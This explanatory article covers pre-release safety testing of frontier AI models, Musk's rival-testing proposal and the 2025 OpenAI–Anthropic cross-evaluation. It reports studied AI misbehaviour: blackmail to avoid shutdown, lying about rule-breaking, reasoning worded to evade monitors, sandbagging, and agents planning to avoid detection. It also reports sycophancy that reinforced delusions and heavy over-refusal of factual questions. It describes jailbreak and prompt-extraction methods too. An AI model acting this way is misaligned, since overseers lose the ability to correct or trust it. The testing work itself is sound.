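# Giving rival AI developers access to new models before release, to look for dangers

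## What testing a model before release involves

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The few companies that train such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, are usually called developers or labs. Before a developer releases a new model to the public or to paying customers, its staff test the model for dangers, and they often let a few outsiders test it too.

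Developers train a model in two broad stages. First, their computers adjust the model's weights, which are billions of numbers, until the model predicts text well. Then they train it further to follow instructions, use software tools and refuse certain requests. They also add filters that block dangerous questions and answers, and they monitor the model's use for misuse. Refusal training, filters and monitoring make up the model's safeguards.

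The developer saves versions of the model, called checkpoints, during development. Testing usually starts while the model is still changing, so outsiders may test a checkpoint that differs from the version customers get. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview through a simulated 32-step cyberattack. The model finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, The Decoder reported. A month later, a newer checkpoint finished it in 6 of 10, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). With only ten attempts each, luck could account for some of that gap, but the newer checkpoint also completed a second simulation that no earlier model had completed.

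Developers test before release because they can still add safeguards, restrict the model to a few users, or postpone the launch. Most have also promised to do so. Twelve companies had published safety policies by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, an independent organisation that also tests models. Nine of the policies contain capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the developer must add protections. Under OpenAI's policy, for example, a model that reaches the "High" level cannot be released until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and one that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards even during development. California law also requires a large developer to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments by the time it releases a new frontier model, and to disclose how far outside evaluators took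 part.

### Capability and behaviour

Testers look for two kinds of danger, and they need different tests for each.

A dangerous capability is an ability that could cause severe harm if someone used it, such as the ability to guide a person with basic scientific training through making a known biological weapon. Misaligned behaviour is conduct that the developer did not intend. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* mentions a recent case in which an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own through software) sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. The problem was the agent's conduct, since sending a message takes no rare ability.

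Testers check for a capability by trying hard to bring it out, which is called elicitation. They give the model better prompts, better tools and more computing time, and sometimes train it further. One success proves that the model has the capability, but repeated failures are much weaker evidence that it doesn't, because another tester with better methods might succeed. OpenAI's policy is therefore to treat any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do.

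A behaviour test checks what the model does when nobody is trying to make it misbehave. The tester wants the model with its normal training intact, in situations like those it will meet in use, and a record of every step it took. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent testing, told the Associated Press that an agent might book a flight correctly but make a huge mistake along the way. A tester who checks only the booking will miss that mistake.

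Another problem with behaviour tests is that a model may act differently if it detects that it is being tested. Deliberately underperforming on a test is called sandbagging. Tests can be hard to conceal. In an experiment that AISI described in April 2026, its staff put an open-source agent in a sealed environment and tried to hide where it was, but the agent still worked out the institute's name and the identity of a human operator.

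### One test from start to finish

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, published on 1 December 2026, covers two OpenAI models and an older one, GPT-5.6 Sol. The procedure is the same before and after a launch.

AISI first chose a danger to test for, which was that a model working alone could break into a well-defended company network in which nobody had planted a way through. Its staff then built a simulated network called Zero Energy, belonging to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that SpecterOps, an American security firm, helped build the network and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. The model's task was to obtain the scrambled password of the administrator who controls the research systems. Scoring is simple because a model either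 obtains it or doesn't.

Testers use different tasks for different dangers. For chemistry, the company Scale AI worked with the US government's testing centre on a set of 600 questions, which experts curated and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale withheld the questions so that no model could have been trained on them.

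To elicit the models' full abilities, AISI switched off their cyber safeguards and gave each one a computer set up for security testing, with a connection to the simulated network but no login. It told the models the objective and gave no further guidance. Results depend a good deal on how many tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) a model can use in a run. In the April test of Mythos Preview, results were still improving when the model reached its limit of 100 million tokens.

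Models do not act identically each time, so testers repeat the task, using software called a test harness to run and score the attempts. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. All-or-nothing scores like these are clear but coarse, and testers often want finer ones. In the April simulation, AISI also counted steps, and Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 on average. The security firm Irregular instead sorts its tasks by difficulty. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of the easy challenges in one suite, 39% of the hard ones and none of the hardest class.

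The next step is to compare the results with a threshold, which takes more judgment than the other steps. Most thresholds are described in words. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level for biology if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, and somebody has to judge whether a given score amounts to that. A few developers use numbers. xAI's policy allows release only if the model answers fewer than 1 in 20 of a set of restricted biology and chemistry questions, though that figure measures how well the safeguards work, not what the model could do without them.

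The last step is to write a report that explains how far readers can trust the result. AISI gave reasons why its results might overstate or understate what the models can do. No human defenders were watching the network, some standard Windows protections were off, and a mistake in the router's settings let the models start from further inside than AISI had intended. But the models might have done better with a larger budget or a human helper, and AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling" (quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026).

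Preparation took far longer than the test itself. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network. The median run lasted 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, at a cost of $168, and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. A tester with tasks already built can therefore get a result within days, but building a test for an unfamiliar danger would probably take longer.

### Kinds of access

What testers can find also depends on the access the developer gives them. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts types of access by depth. Deeper access makes the results more reliable but increases the risk to the developer.

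The shallowest kind of access is through an API with the safeguards on. The tester sends requests over a network and reads the replies, much as a customer would. This is enough to observe the model's ordinary behaviour and test whether its safeguards can be bypassed. It is a poor way to measure capability, because a model that refuses to answer can look like one that doesn't know the answer. The developer risks least with this kind of access, but the tester still learns how good an unreleased product is and could use the replies to train another model, which is called distillation.

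With the filters off, any remaining refusals come from the model's own training, so the tester can work out how much the filters were contributing. But dangerous answers then leave the developer's servers. A tester who can switch the filters on and off also learns which requests get past them, and that information would be useful to an attacker.

A helpful-only version also lacks the refusals, because the developer has trained it to answer any request, harmful or not. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company gave such versions of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 to a panel of experts, who tried their own biological scenarios and scored how much the model would help a novice. This is the best version for testing capabilities. It would also be useful to criminals, and Charnock and colleagues raise the possibility that a malicious evaluator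 could use one to carry out a cyberattack.

Visible reasoning, also known as chain of thought, is the steps a model writes out before its answer. A tester who can read them has a better chance of telling whether a model is unable to do a task or is sandbagging (underperforming on purpose), and OpenAI has given several outside organisations this access for that purpose. The risk to the developer is mostly commercial, because a competitor could train its own model on this record of how the developer's model solves problems.

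Fine-tuning lets testers train the model further on examples they choose. It gives a more reliable estimate of the most the model could do, and some idea of what thieves could do with stolen weights. But examples that remove a model's safeguards are dangerous if they leak. Testers with this level of access may also see the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, from which a skilled person can reconstruct parts of its design. Large-scale fine-tuning is also expensive. When OpenAI wanted a worst-case estimate for gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights it was about to publish, it did the training itself and asked outsiders to review the method, because few organisations outside the major labs have the necessary equipment and skill. Rival developers have both, which is a point in favour of using them as testers.

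The last level of access gives testers the weights themselves and a full view of the model's internal computations. Testers can then look for hidden behaviours that no amount of questioning would reliably reveal. This puts the developer's main asset at risk, since anyone who copies the weights has the model. The developer can reduce the risk by keeping the weights on its own servers and letting testers examine them through a controlled connection or on its premises. Even so, when Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried this level of access on a model whose weights were secret. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outside testers typically just question the model through an interface, with no view of its internals.

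Testers also need information, such as the developer's own test results, and time, of which they have mostly had days instead of weeks.

### Who tests now

The developer's own staff test the model first. They have the most access to it and the most time with it, but they work for a company that wants to launch it.

Government institutes are the second group. AISI typically tests models before release, but its access depends on the goodwill of others. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American officials had tested them, according to a Politico report cited in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). The administration had reversed that request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report cited in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). AISI's American counterpart,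 now named the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. The Associated Press found in November that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

Independent evaluators, such as METR, Apollo Research and Irregular, also test models under contract. OpenAI has its evaluators sign confidentiality agreements, reviews what they write before publication, and offers payment that never depends on the result. A developer can also limit evaluators' access or choose not to use them. Access has recently widened in some cases. OpenAI agreed in late 2026 to let four evaluators see checkpoints, source code and training data, according to IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

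Competing developers are not normally among the testers before release, and Elon Musk's proposal of July 2026 would add them. OpenAI's 2025 account of its outside testing lists government institutes, specialist firms and subject experts, but no rival lab. xAI's policy mentions "industry peers" among those it consults about how misuse might unfold, but that is much less than giving them access to an unreleased model. The obvious obstacle is commercial secrecy. Charnock and colleagues worry that an evaluator who works for several developers may accidentally carry know-how from one to another, and a competitor would have reason to do so deliberately. One existing remedy is the clean team, a group of employees who may see another company's confidential information but take no part in their own company's competitive decisions.

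## Musk's proposal of 2026: one or two weeks for competitors

Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, the rocket company that now owns xAI, has proposed the idea twice. He first described it to Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of The Economist, in an interview recorded on 20 July 2026 and published three days later. He raised it again on 14 September, speaking by video to the All-In Summit, a technology conference in Los Angeles. After the July recording, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, so the disclosure did not prompt Musk's first proposal, though he cited the incident in September.

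### The steps

Musk's proposal starts with a call every few weeks in which the leading companies would discuss safety and security problems, according to *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI already exchange information about vulnerabilities and threats through an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, but they don't show one another unreleased models.

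Next, each developer would give its competitors access to a new model one or two weeks before release. In September, Musk said this access would be through an API, according to Infobae's *Elon Musk destaca a Anthropic frente a OpenAI* (2026).

The rivals would then run their own tests. Musk pointed out that AI companies already have test harnesses, and he wants each company to run its harness on every other company's models. The tests he mentioned check whether a model would help someone make biological or nuclear weapons, and whether it deliberately deceives people.

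A rival that found something worrying would tell the developer, which could then fix it. Between July and September, Musk changed his account of what would happen if the developer did nothing. Reuters, in a report carried by CNA, quoted him in July as saying that ignoring serious concerns would be "the moment for government to step in". According to Asianet Newsable, rivals would report risks to the US and Chinese governments. In September he put more emphasis on publicity. A rival could announce that the release was unsafe, and Musk expected the threat of lawsuits or prosecution to make the developer act. He seems to have reasoned that a developer could hardly claim ignorance if it released a model after such a warning and the model caused harm. Unlike a government with the right legal powers, though, a rival that issues a public warning cannot block the release.

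Musk proposed that xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four of the leading Chinese companies take part, according to La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos*, which cites a CNBC report. With eight or nine companies taking part, each new model would have seven or eight rival testers. Amazon and Microsoft belong to the Frontier Model Forum but aren't on Musk's list.

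Musk said the scheme needs China to be effective and suggested an agreement with China, according to the Chinese financial site 东方财富网's *想要AI更安全 先让对手来“挑刺”* (2026). Kimi K3 gives him some support. This Chinese model, whose weights anyone can download, reached frontier-level performance in the summer of 2026, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Nobody can recall a model once people have copies of its weights, so a check before release matters more for Kimi K3 than for a model that stays on its developer's servers. The developer of an open model also gives up less by sharing it early, since its competitors will have the weights within two weeks anyway.

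### Musk's reasons

In July Musk's main argument was about expertise. He said that an official who "isn't driving the frontier of AI" would find it difficult to know whether a model should be released, and that competitors are better placed to judge. This may be true of the American testing centre, which has few resources, but it's too sweeping as a general claim, since AISI is also a government body and it built the demanding Zero Energy test. Competitors' biggest technical advantage over officials is their capacity for large-scale fine-tuning, but they could make little use of it with ordinary API access.

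He also made an argument about incentives, saying that "competitors can keep each other honest". A rival, unlike the developer's own staff, loses nothing if the launch is late. In September he compared the current system to students grading their own homework.

Another reason to let competitors examine a model is that even a developer with no wish to hide anything can miss its flaws. Musk compared a developer to an author who can no longer see the errors in a manuscript and needs someone else to proofread it, according to 李's abridged Chinese transcript of the September remarks in *马斯克提出AI安全新思路*.

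The same article reports that Musk worries about overfitting, which happens when a developer improves a model against particular tests until it passes them without being any safer. Another company's tests would help, provided the developer hasn't seen them. But Musk also suggested that companies publish their test harnesses as open source, which would let developers train on the tests. Scale AI withheld its chemistry questions to prevent that. The companies could avoid this problem by publishing the software that runs the tests and keeping the questions private.

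Musk's best argument is probably speed, since the companies could start with a contract among themselves, without waiting for a new law or agency. When Minton Beddoes asked when the system should begin, he said "immediately", and he thought even six months would be a long delay at the current pace of development. In September he accepted that more regulation might follow, perhaps including a regulator created by Congress.

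Musk's model for this kind of self-policing is the American film industry, which set up its own ratings system under pressure from government censors. The comparison is loose because a board run by the industry's trade association rates the films, which makes the system closer to an industry standards body than to testing by rivals. The rating also only tells audiences what a film contains, and doesn't by itself stop the studio from releasing it.

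Musk admitted that his method might not be perfect, but said it would make finding problems far more likely. More testers with different tests should find more problems, but how many more is a guess. The members of the Frontier Model Forum weren't sharing unreleased models when he made the proposal, so there were no results on which to base an estimate.

### What Musk left open

Musk gave an outline, and the companies would have to settle a good deal before they could use it.

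The developer and its competitors would first need to agree on which version of the model to share. If the developer shares the finished model two weeks before launch, it has little time to change anything. Results from an earlier checkpoint may not hold for the version customers get. AISI's results for Claude Mythos Preview, for example, changed noticeably between two checkpoints.

The safeguards are a harder problem, because a proper test of the weapons dangers Musk named needs a helpful-only version of the model. Developers would have to give several competitors, some of them in China, a model that will answer dangerous questions, which is much more than "API access" suggests. Deception tests pose a similar problem, because the reasoning that testers would want to read is also useful to a competitor. Musk cited the reasoning of the agents in the Hugging Face case as evidence that they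 had planned to avoid detection.

It's also unclear who would run the tests. Musk sometimes seems to mean that a rival's staff would run their own harness on the new model, and sometimes that every company would run everyone else's harness on its own model. The first arrangement would expose the developer's model to a competitor. Under the second, competitors would have to hand over their tests, and the developer would again be evaluating its own model.

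The model use needed for testing may be affordable. At the median cost AISI reported, twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra come to about $2,000. A full set of tests would cost many times that, but skilled staff are more likely to be in short supply than money. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all released new models in the month before The Economist published the interview. If eight or nine companies joined the scheme, four releases in a month would mean around 30 separate tests by rivals. Each company would have three or four models to examine, with a week or two for each.

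The companies would need a shared definition of a serious concern, which their own policies don't provide. xAI's limit is numerical (a model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions), while OpenAI's thresholds are mostly written in words. Suppose xAI found that an OpenAI model answered 1 in 10 of those questions. The model would be unfit for release by xAI's standard, but OpenAI could reply that it never adopted that standard and that the answers wouldn't give a novice meaningful help. Musk didn't say who would settle such a dispute before the government steps in.

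It is also unclear whether the developer would delay a release to fix a danger that a rival found. The rival might find it on the last day of its two weeks, and a fix might take a month. If the launch date doesn't move, the developer has good reason to leave a late finding until after the release.

Musk would let rivals warn the public, but they would need evidence to support a warning. Explaining how they got the model to give a dangerous answer would help criminals do the same, but without those details the public would have to take a competitor's word.

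### Copying, and xAI's own position

The host at the All-In Summit asked Musk whether companies would use the tests to steal from one another. Musk replied that every test leaves a record in the logs, so an attempt at distillation should be easy to spot. Logs would help against crude copying. For example, a tester would have trouble justifying a request for a million essays on everyday subjects as a test for weapons risks. But a large set of safety tests also produces many answers, and the developer's logs can't show what a competitor does with them later. Logs also can't stop the competitor from learning how good the new model is, and they would give the developer a copy of the competitor's test questions.

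Developers have a particular reason to worry about xAI. According to *Musk Admits Grok Used OpenAI Models*, in the newsletter Awesome Agents, Musk testified in 2026, during his court fight with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that xAI had "partly" used OpenAI's models to help train its own model, Grok. The testimony makes a promise based on logs harder to accept, though it doesn't show that xAI would misuse a safety test.

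xAI also isn't a member of the Frontier Model Forum. The exchange would be uneven, too. Musk told The Economist that Anthropic leads the field, and in September he named Anthropic and OpenAI as the two leading companies. By his own account, then, xAI would get an early look at stronger models than the ones it offered in return.

These doubts don't count against the idea itself, which would also apply to xAI. Musk could answer some of them by joining the Forum, or by giving competitors access to xAI's next model before any other developer agreed to do the same.

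### Hassabis's industry body

Six days before Musk recorded his interview, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, published a plan for a US-led Frontier AI Standards Body. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that American brokers fund and that regulates them under the supervision of a government agency.

Developers would at first voluntarily share their models with the body Hassabis proposed, up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The body would write and keep revising benchmarks for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological risks and deceptive behaviour. Hassabis hoped to have it working by the end of the year. Its reviews could later become compulsory, and a model would then have to pass before its developer could sell it.

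Musk's plan and Hassabis's cover many of the same dangers, but they differ in who does the testing. Under Hassabis's plan, a developer shows its model to one organisation with no product to sell, which removes most of the worry about copying. Every model faces the same tests, so the results are comparable. Musk's plan would bring in more testers with a wider range of methods, but each competes with the company it is testing. Hassabis's plan allows at least twice as long for testing and includes a way to become binding. Musk's could start sooner, because the companies already have testers and would not need to set up an organisation first.

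The plans also treat China differently. Musk wants Chinese companies to take part as equals, while Hassabis's body would be American-led. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* questions why companies outside the US would submit to American approval. The only incentive Hassabis gives is that developers would eventually need to pass the body's assessment. China had already called for a global AI organisation open to every country.

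Musk supports Hassabis's plan as well as his own. He and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, publicly endorsed Hassabis's plan, according to Webull's *Elon Musk Just Agreed With Google*. Musk endorsed it again in the Economist interview, where he offered the calls and early access as steps companies could take at once. According to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, Bloomberg reported three days after Hassabis published his plan that White House officials were reviewing a proposal based on the FINRA model and developed with the involvement of Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

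### Responses

The leaders of other developers agreed that someone outside the company should check new models, but they preferred a separate institution to a competitor. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wanted a federal agency that could block a release from its first day, and Altman wanted an American-led international forum modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Both had stated these positions by 16 July, before Musk's interview.

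When Musk spoke in September, he acknowledged that xAI's rivals had not accepted his proposal. Two days earlier, Amodei had published an essay calling for slower development and for embedded evaluators, who would work inside a developer and check its safety practices. These evaluators would see far more than a rival with API access, and they would have no competing model to train. Musk had posted that Amodei was right, but he explained at the summit that he agreed about the danger and was not endorsing a particular form of regulation.

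American officials' comments on the wider AI debate suit Musk's approach fairly well. President Trump dismissed the fears as a hoax. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, told CNBC that the private sector was the right place to deal with concerns about AI, and that the government would use law enforcement where necessary. This leaves room for companies to test each other's models, but it is largely unclear whether the government would act on a rival's warning, which the July version depended on.

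Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, took a different view at the same summit. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *马斯克质疑AI巨头自相矛盾* (2026), he called AI safety primarily an engineering problem and said that companies should focus on building the technology safely instead of slowing the whole industry down. Testing by rivals is compatible with his view, since a week or two of checks need not slow development much.

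StartupCafe.ro reports that Musk thought China would probably agree to take part, but according to La Nouvelle Tribune (2026), he conceded that nobody could force it to. Nobody could force his American competitors to take part either. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two he considers furthest ahead, had already tested each other's released models in 2025, and they reportedly drafted an agreement of their own in 2026.

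## The 2025 exchange: OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, and both published their findings on 27 August. They wanted to understand problems that their own tests might have missed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). The exchange is the closest published trial of what Musk later proposed, but every model in it was already on sale, so no finding could delay a release.

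### How the exchange worked

Anthropic tested four OpenAI models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 answer directly, while o3 and o4-mini are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which can work either way. Each company also ran its tests on its own models for comparison. GPT-5 wasn't part of the exchange because OpenAI had not yet released it. Anthropic also couldn't test o3-pro, then OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because it didn't work with Anthropic's testing software, according to the company's account, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025).

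Both companies tested through the public API, and each relaxed some of the filters around its own models that would have blocked the tests. The models kept their refusal training, so neither company had a helpful-only version of the other's models. OpenAI could read the Claude models' reasoning, and its report quotes long passages of it, but Anthropic could not use any test that depends on reading a model's private reasoning.

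Each company chose its own tests, mostly ones it already used in-house, and adapted them as little as possible. The companies shared their results with each other before publication. Anthropic said this was meant to prevent major misunderstandings about how either company had used the other's models. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, helped arrange the exchange.

Both companies focused on what models would try to do in difficult simulated situations. They did not estimate how often such situations occur in real use or whether the models' attempts would succeed.

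### OpenAI's tests of Claude

A business that builds a product on a model gives the model standing instructions, called a system prompt, which are supposed to outrank a user's requests when the two conflict. OpenAI (2025) hid a password in the system prompt and tried to trick each model into revealing it, for example by asking for a poem whose first letters spelled it out. Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 got perfect scores. In a harder version with a secret phrase, the Claude models matched or slightly beat o3 and o4-mini.

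The Claude models also did best when a user tried over several messages to talk the model out of its instructions, with o3 slightly behind. But people working for OpenAI had written those messages to exploit weaknesses in OpenAI's own models, and OpenAI replayed them to Claude word for word, so they may have missed weaknesses specific to Claude. Any developer testing a rival's model will have this problem to some degree, because developers usually develop their tests on their own models.

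A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's refusal training. OpenAI took 60 forbidden questions from StrongREJECT, a published test, and disguised each one in about 20 ways to make roughly 1,200 prompts. The Claude models scored a little below o3 and o4-mini, but OpenAI's staff read the answers and concluded that most of the gap came from mistakes by the grading software. In one case, a landlord asked how to hide his dislike of certain tenants. Opus 4 told him to apply the same lawful criteria to every applicant, and the software marked that answer as a failure.

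The staff did find one real weakness in the Claude models, which were more likely than o3 to answer a harmful question if the user put it in the past tense, as though asking about history. The same phrasing worked more consistently on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 than on o3 or the Claude models.

In another test, OpenAI told each model to act as a maths tutor who never gives away the answer, then tried to talk it into giving it away. Sonnet 4 with reasoning turned off did far better than Opus 4 with reasoning turned on, even though reasoning usually helps. The most effective prompt was a calm message from someone claiming to be a fellow tutor evaluating the model's teaching, which worked on all but one of the models.

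**Invented facts and refusals.** OpenAI asked the models factual questions without letting them search the web. The Claude models refused up to 70% of the time. They made very few false statements about real people, largely because they answered so few questions. o3 and o4-mini refused almost ten times less often. o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models, but also more wrong ones.

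On a second set of short factual questions, the two Claude models refused to answer more often than o3 and were about as accurate as o3 when they did answer. Both Claude models refused about a third of the history questions, but Opus 4 refused 62% of the music questions and Sonnet 4 refused 81%. All the models do extremely well on such questions when they can search the web, so these results are weak evidence about ordinary use.

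**Deception.** OpenAI and Apollo Research had built 13 simulated settings that tempt a model to break a rule and lie about it. OpenAI ran each one 100 times. In one setting, a model could get a restricted tool only by promising its supervisor not to use it, and then learned that using it would produce a much better result. In another, OpenAI gave the model an impossible programming task and checked whether it would claim to have finished.

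o3 and Sonnet 4 deceived least often. Opus 4 with reasoning turned on and o4-mini did worst. Each company thus had one of the better models and one of the worse ones, and OpenAI found almost no difference between the companies overall. That is a little surprising, since OpenAI had developed nearly all of the settings to catch its own smaller reasoning models.

When o3 was about to lie, it usually wrote that plainly in its reasoning. Opus 4 used milder language, such as planning to present an unauthorised change as a possible misunderstanding, which would make the lie harder for a person or program monitoring its reasoning to spot. OpenAI could see this difference only because it had access to both models' reasoning. Some models also wrote that they were probably in a test, which makes their good behaviour harder to interpret.

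### Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models

Anthropic did most of its testing with an automated auditor, a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4 that played the users and made up the setting. It held long conversations with the models, starting from 250 prompts. Another copy of Opus 4 then scored the models, in most cases without being told which one it was grading, and staff also read many of the conversations. For its misuse scores, Anthropic averaged results from about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. Bowman and colleagues warn that the absolute scores mean little because they depend on a fairly arbitrary choice of prompts, but that clear differences between models are more meaningful.

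The most serious finding about OpenAI's models was that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped simulated users with plainly harmful tasks when the system prompt encouraged cooperation. These included making drugs and bombs, planning terrorist attacks and writing spyware. In most cases the auditor only had to ask, though it sometimes had to retry or offer a flimsy excuse. Opus 4 did many of the same things but resisted more. Sonnet 4 was about as cautious as o3, but it refused needlessly in less than 1% of conversations, compared with about 4% for o3, the highest rate.

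In a second experiment, Anthropic had an auditor based on Sonnet 4 choose its own lines of attack and investigate each model 50 times. The auditor got harmful answers out of all six models, and this time o3 did no better than the Claude models. Anthropic's two methods therefore gave different results for o3 on misuse.

Each of those investigations took about half an hour, so running 50 of them one after another would take roughly 25 hours. A rival that already had the auditor could easily fit this test into Musk's one or two weeks.

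AI researchers call a model sycophantic if it agrees with users or praises them too readily. Anthropic saw this in all the models and considered it a problem in all but o3. The most worrying cases involved simulated users with what looked like delusions. At first a model would typically question the belief and suggest that the user seek help, but after a few more messages it would start to encourage the belief. This was especially common in Opus 4 and GPT-4.1.

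Even o3 did something similar at least once. A simulated cancer patient claimed that an oncologist was poisoning them, and the story grew to include several murders and organised crime. o3 gave detailed advice on collecting evidence and never suggested that the patient might be mistaken.

**Self-preservation.** The figures here come from *Agentic misalignment*, a study of 16 models from several developers that Anthropic was already doing. In its best-known scenario, an AI agent working for a company learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%, according to iAfrica.

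The rate was 9% for o3 and 1% for o4-mini, but these figures can't be compared with the others because Anthropic had to change the scenario for those two models, which had misunderstood the original. Anthropic had also designed the scenario around behaviour it had already seen in Claude, so it may have been more likely to produce that behaviour in Claude than in a competitor's model. Bowman and colleagues treat the results as proof that all these models will sometimes behave this way, not as a measure of which company's models are worse.

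Anthropic also looked for deception and self-preservation in its automated conversations and saw little that worried it. But the auditor often failed to set up these complicated scenarios properly, so Anthropic published no scores for them.

All the models occasionally reported wrongdoing to outsiders without being asked, Opus 4 slightly more often than the others. In one simulation, GPT-4.1 was in charge of a city's water during a drought and emailed journalists about hotels that were getting far more water than the slums. Anthropic also tested whether the models could carry out sabotage or evade oversight, and judged that their success rates were too low for acute concern.

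Anthropic concluded that none of the models was egregiously misaligned, but its report is inconsistent about o4-mini. The opening summary rates o4-mini, like o3, as at least as well aligned as the Claude models. Later, the report groups it with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 as worse on many measures. VentureBeat's *OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* quotes a finding that all three "often looked somewhat more concerning than either Claude model".

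### Dangers neither company measured

The two sets of tests overlapped less than one might expect, given that both companies were looking for misaligned behaviour.

| Danger | OpenAI's tests | Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Disobeying the system prompt or leaking its secrets | Yes | No |
| Jailbreaks | Yes | Partly, in the second auditor's investigations |
| Invented facts | Yes | No |
| Deception | Yes, in 13 settings | Attempted, but no scores published |
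| Willingness to help with crimes or weapons | Partly, through the jailbreak questions | Yes |
| Flattery and support for delusions | No | Yes |
| Self-preservation, including blackmail | No separate test | Yes |
| Reporting wrongdoing without being asked | No | Yes |
| Sabotage and evading oversight | No separate test in its report | Yes |
| Ability to help a novice make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon | No | No |
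| Ability to carry out a cyberattack | No | No |
| Strength of the filters around the models | No | No |

The dangers that neither company measured are mostly capabilities, including the ability to help someone make the biological and nuclear weapons that Musk wants rivals to test for. Anthropic did find that GPT-4.1 would give a simulated user steps for preparing a biological weapon. That shows that the model was willing to answer, but not that the answer would work, or that a novice would get further with it than with a search engine. To find that out, Anthropic would have needed experts to check the answers, as OpenAI's panel later did for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. Similarly, a model that writes an attack program on request may still be unable to break into a defended network.

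This gap was deliberate, since both companies said they were studying what models are inclined to do. But the capabilities of at least one model were also in question. Anthropic had released Opus 4 under stricter protections than Sonnet 4, a decision informed by its own tests. A rival could have checked whether Anthropic was right to treat the two models differently, but OpenAI's published tests don't address that.

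The two companies relaxed some of their filters for the tests, and neither tested the other's filters. If GPT-4.1 gave a dangerous answer in Anthropic's tests, filters might have blocked that answer before it reached a ChatGPT user.

### Unfamiliar models and unequal settings

Bowman and colleagues tested OpenAI's models with software they had built for Claude. The software made models write their tool requests as ordinary text instead of using the dedicated mechanism in OpenAI's API. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in about 6% of conversations, often announcing that they would use a tool and then stopping. Anthropic blamed its own setup. It thought the errors mattered most in the complicated deception and self-preservation scenarios and did not much affect its findings on misuse and flattery.

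The companies also ran Claude differently. OpenAI left Claude's reasoning on in most tests, while Anthropic turned it off in the automated conversations. Comparing Opus 4's results across the two reports therefore means comparing two modes of the same model.

Another problem was that the main comparison showed OpenAI's models at less than their best, because OpenAI tried to treat both companies equally. Its models accept a second kind of standing instruction, the developer message, which Claude doesn't have, so OpenAI left it out. When OpenAI added developer messages to the maths tutor test, o3 scored above 0.98 and GPT-4.1 above 0.75.

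Both companies warned readers against exact comparisons, and heise's *Jailbreak or drug lab?* also describes the two reports as not directly comparable. This makes it hard to rank the models, but it matters less for rival testing, which checks whether one particular model is safe to release. A setup error can still mislead the tester. If a model fails to do something harmful because it can't work with the tester's tool format, the tester may wrongly conclude that it behaves well.

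OpenAI found the tests straightforward to run, and thought that shared software and standards would make another round easier. Anthropic, however, said that coordinating directly with another developer takes a lot of organising and often requires expertise with models its staff don't know well. Under Musk's proposal, each company would have to learn the quirks of several rivals' models.

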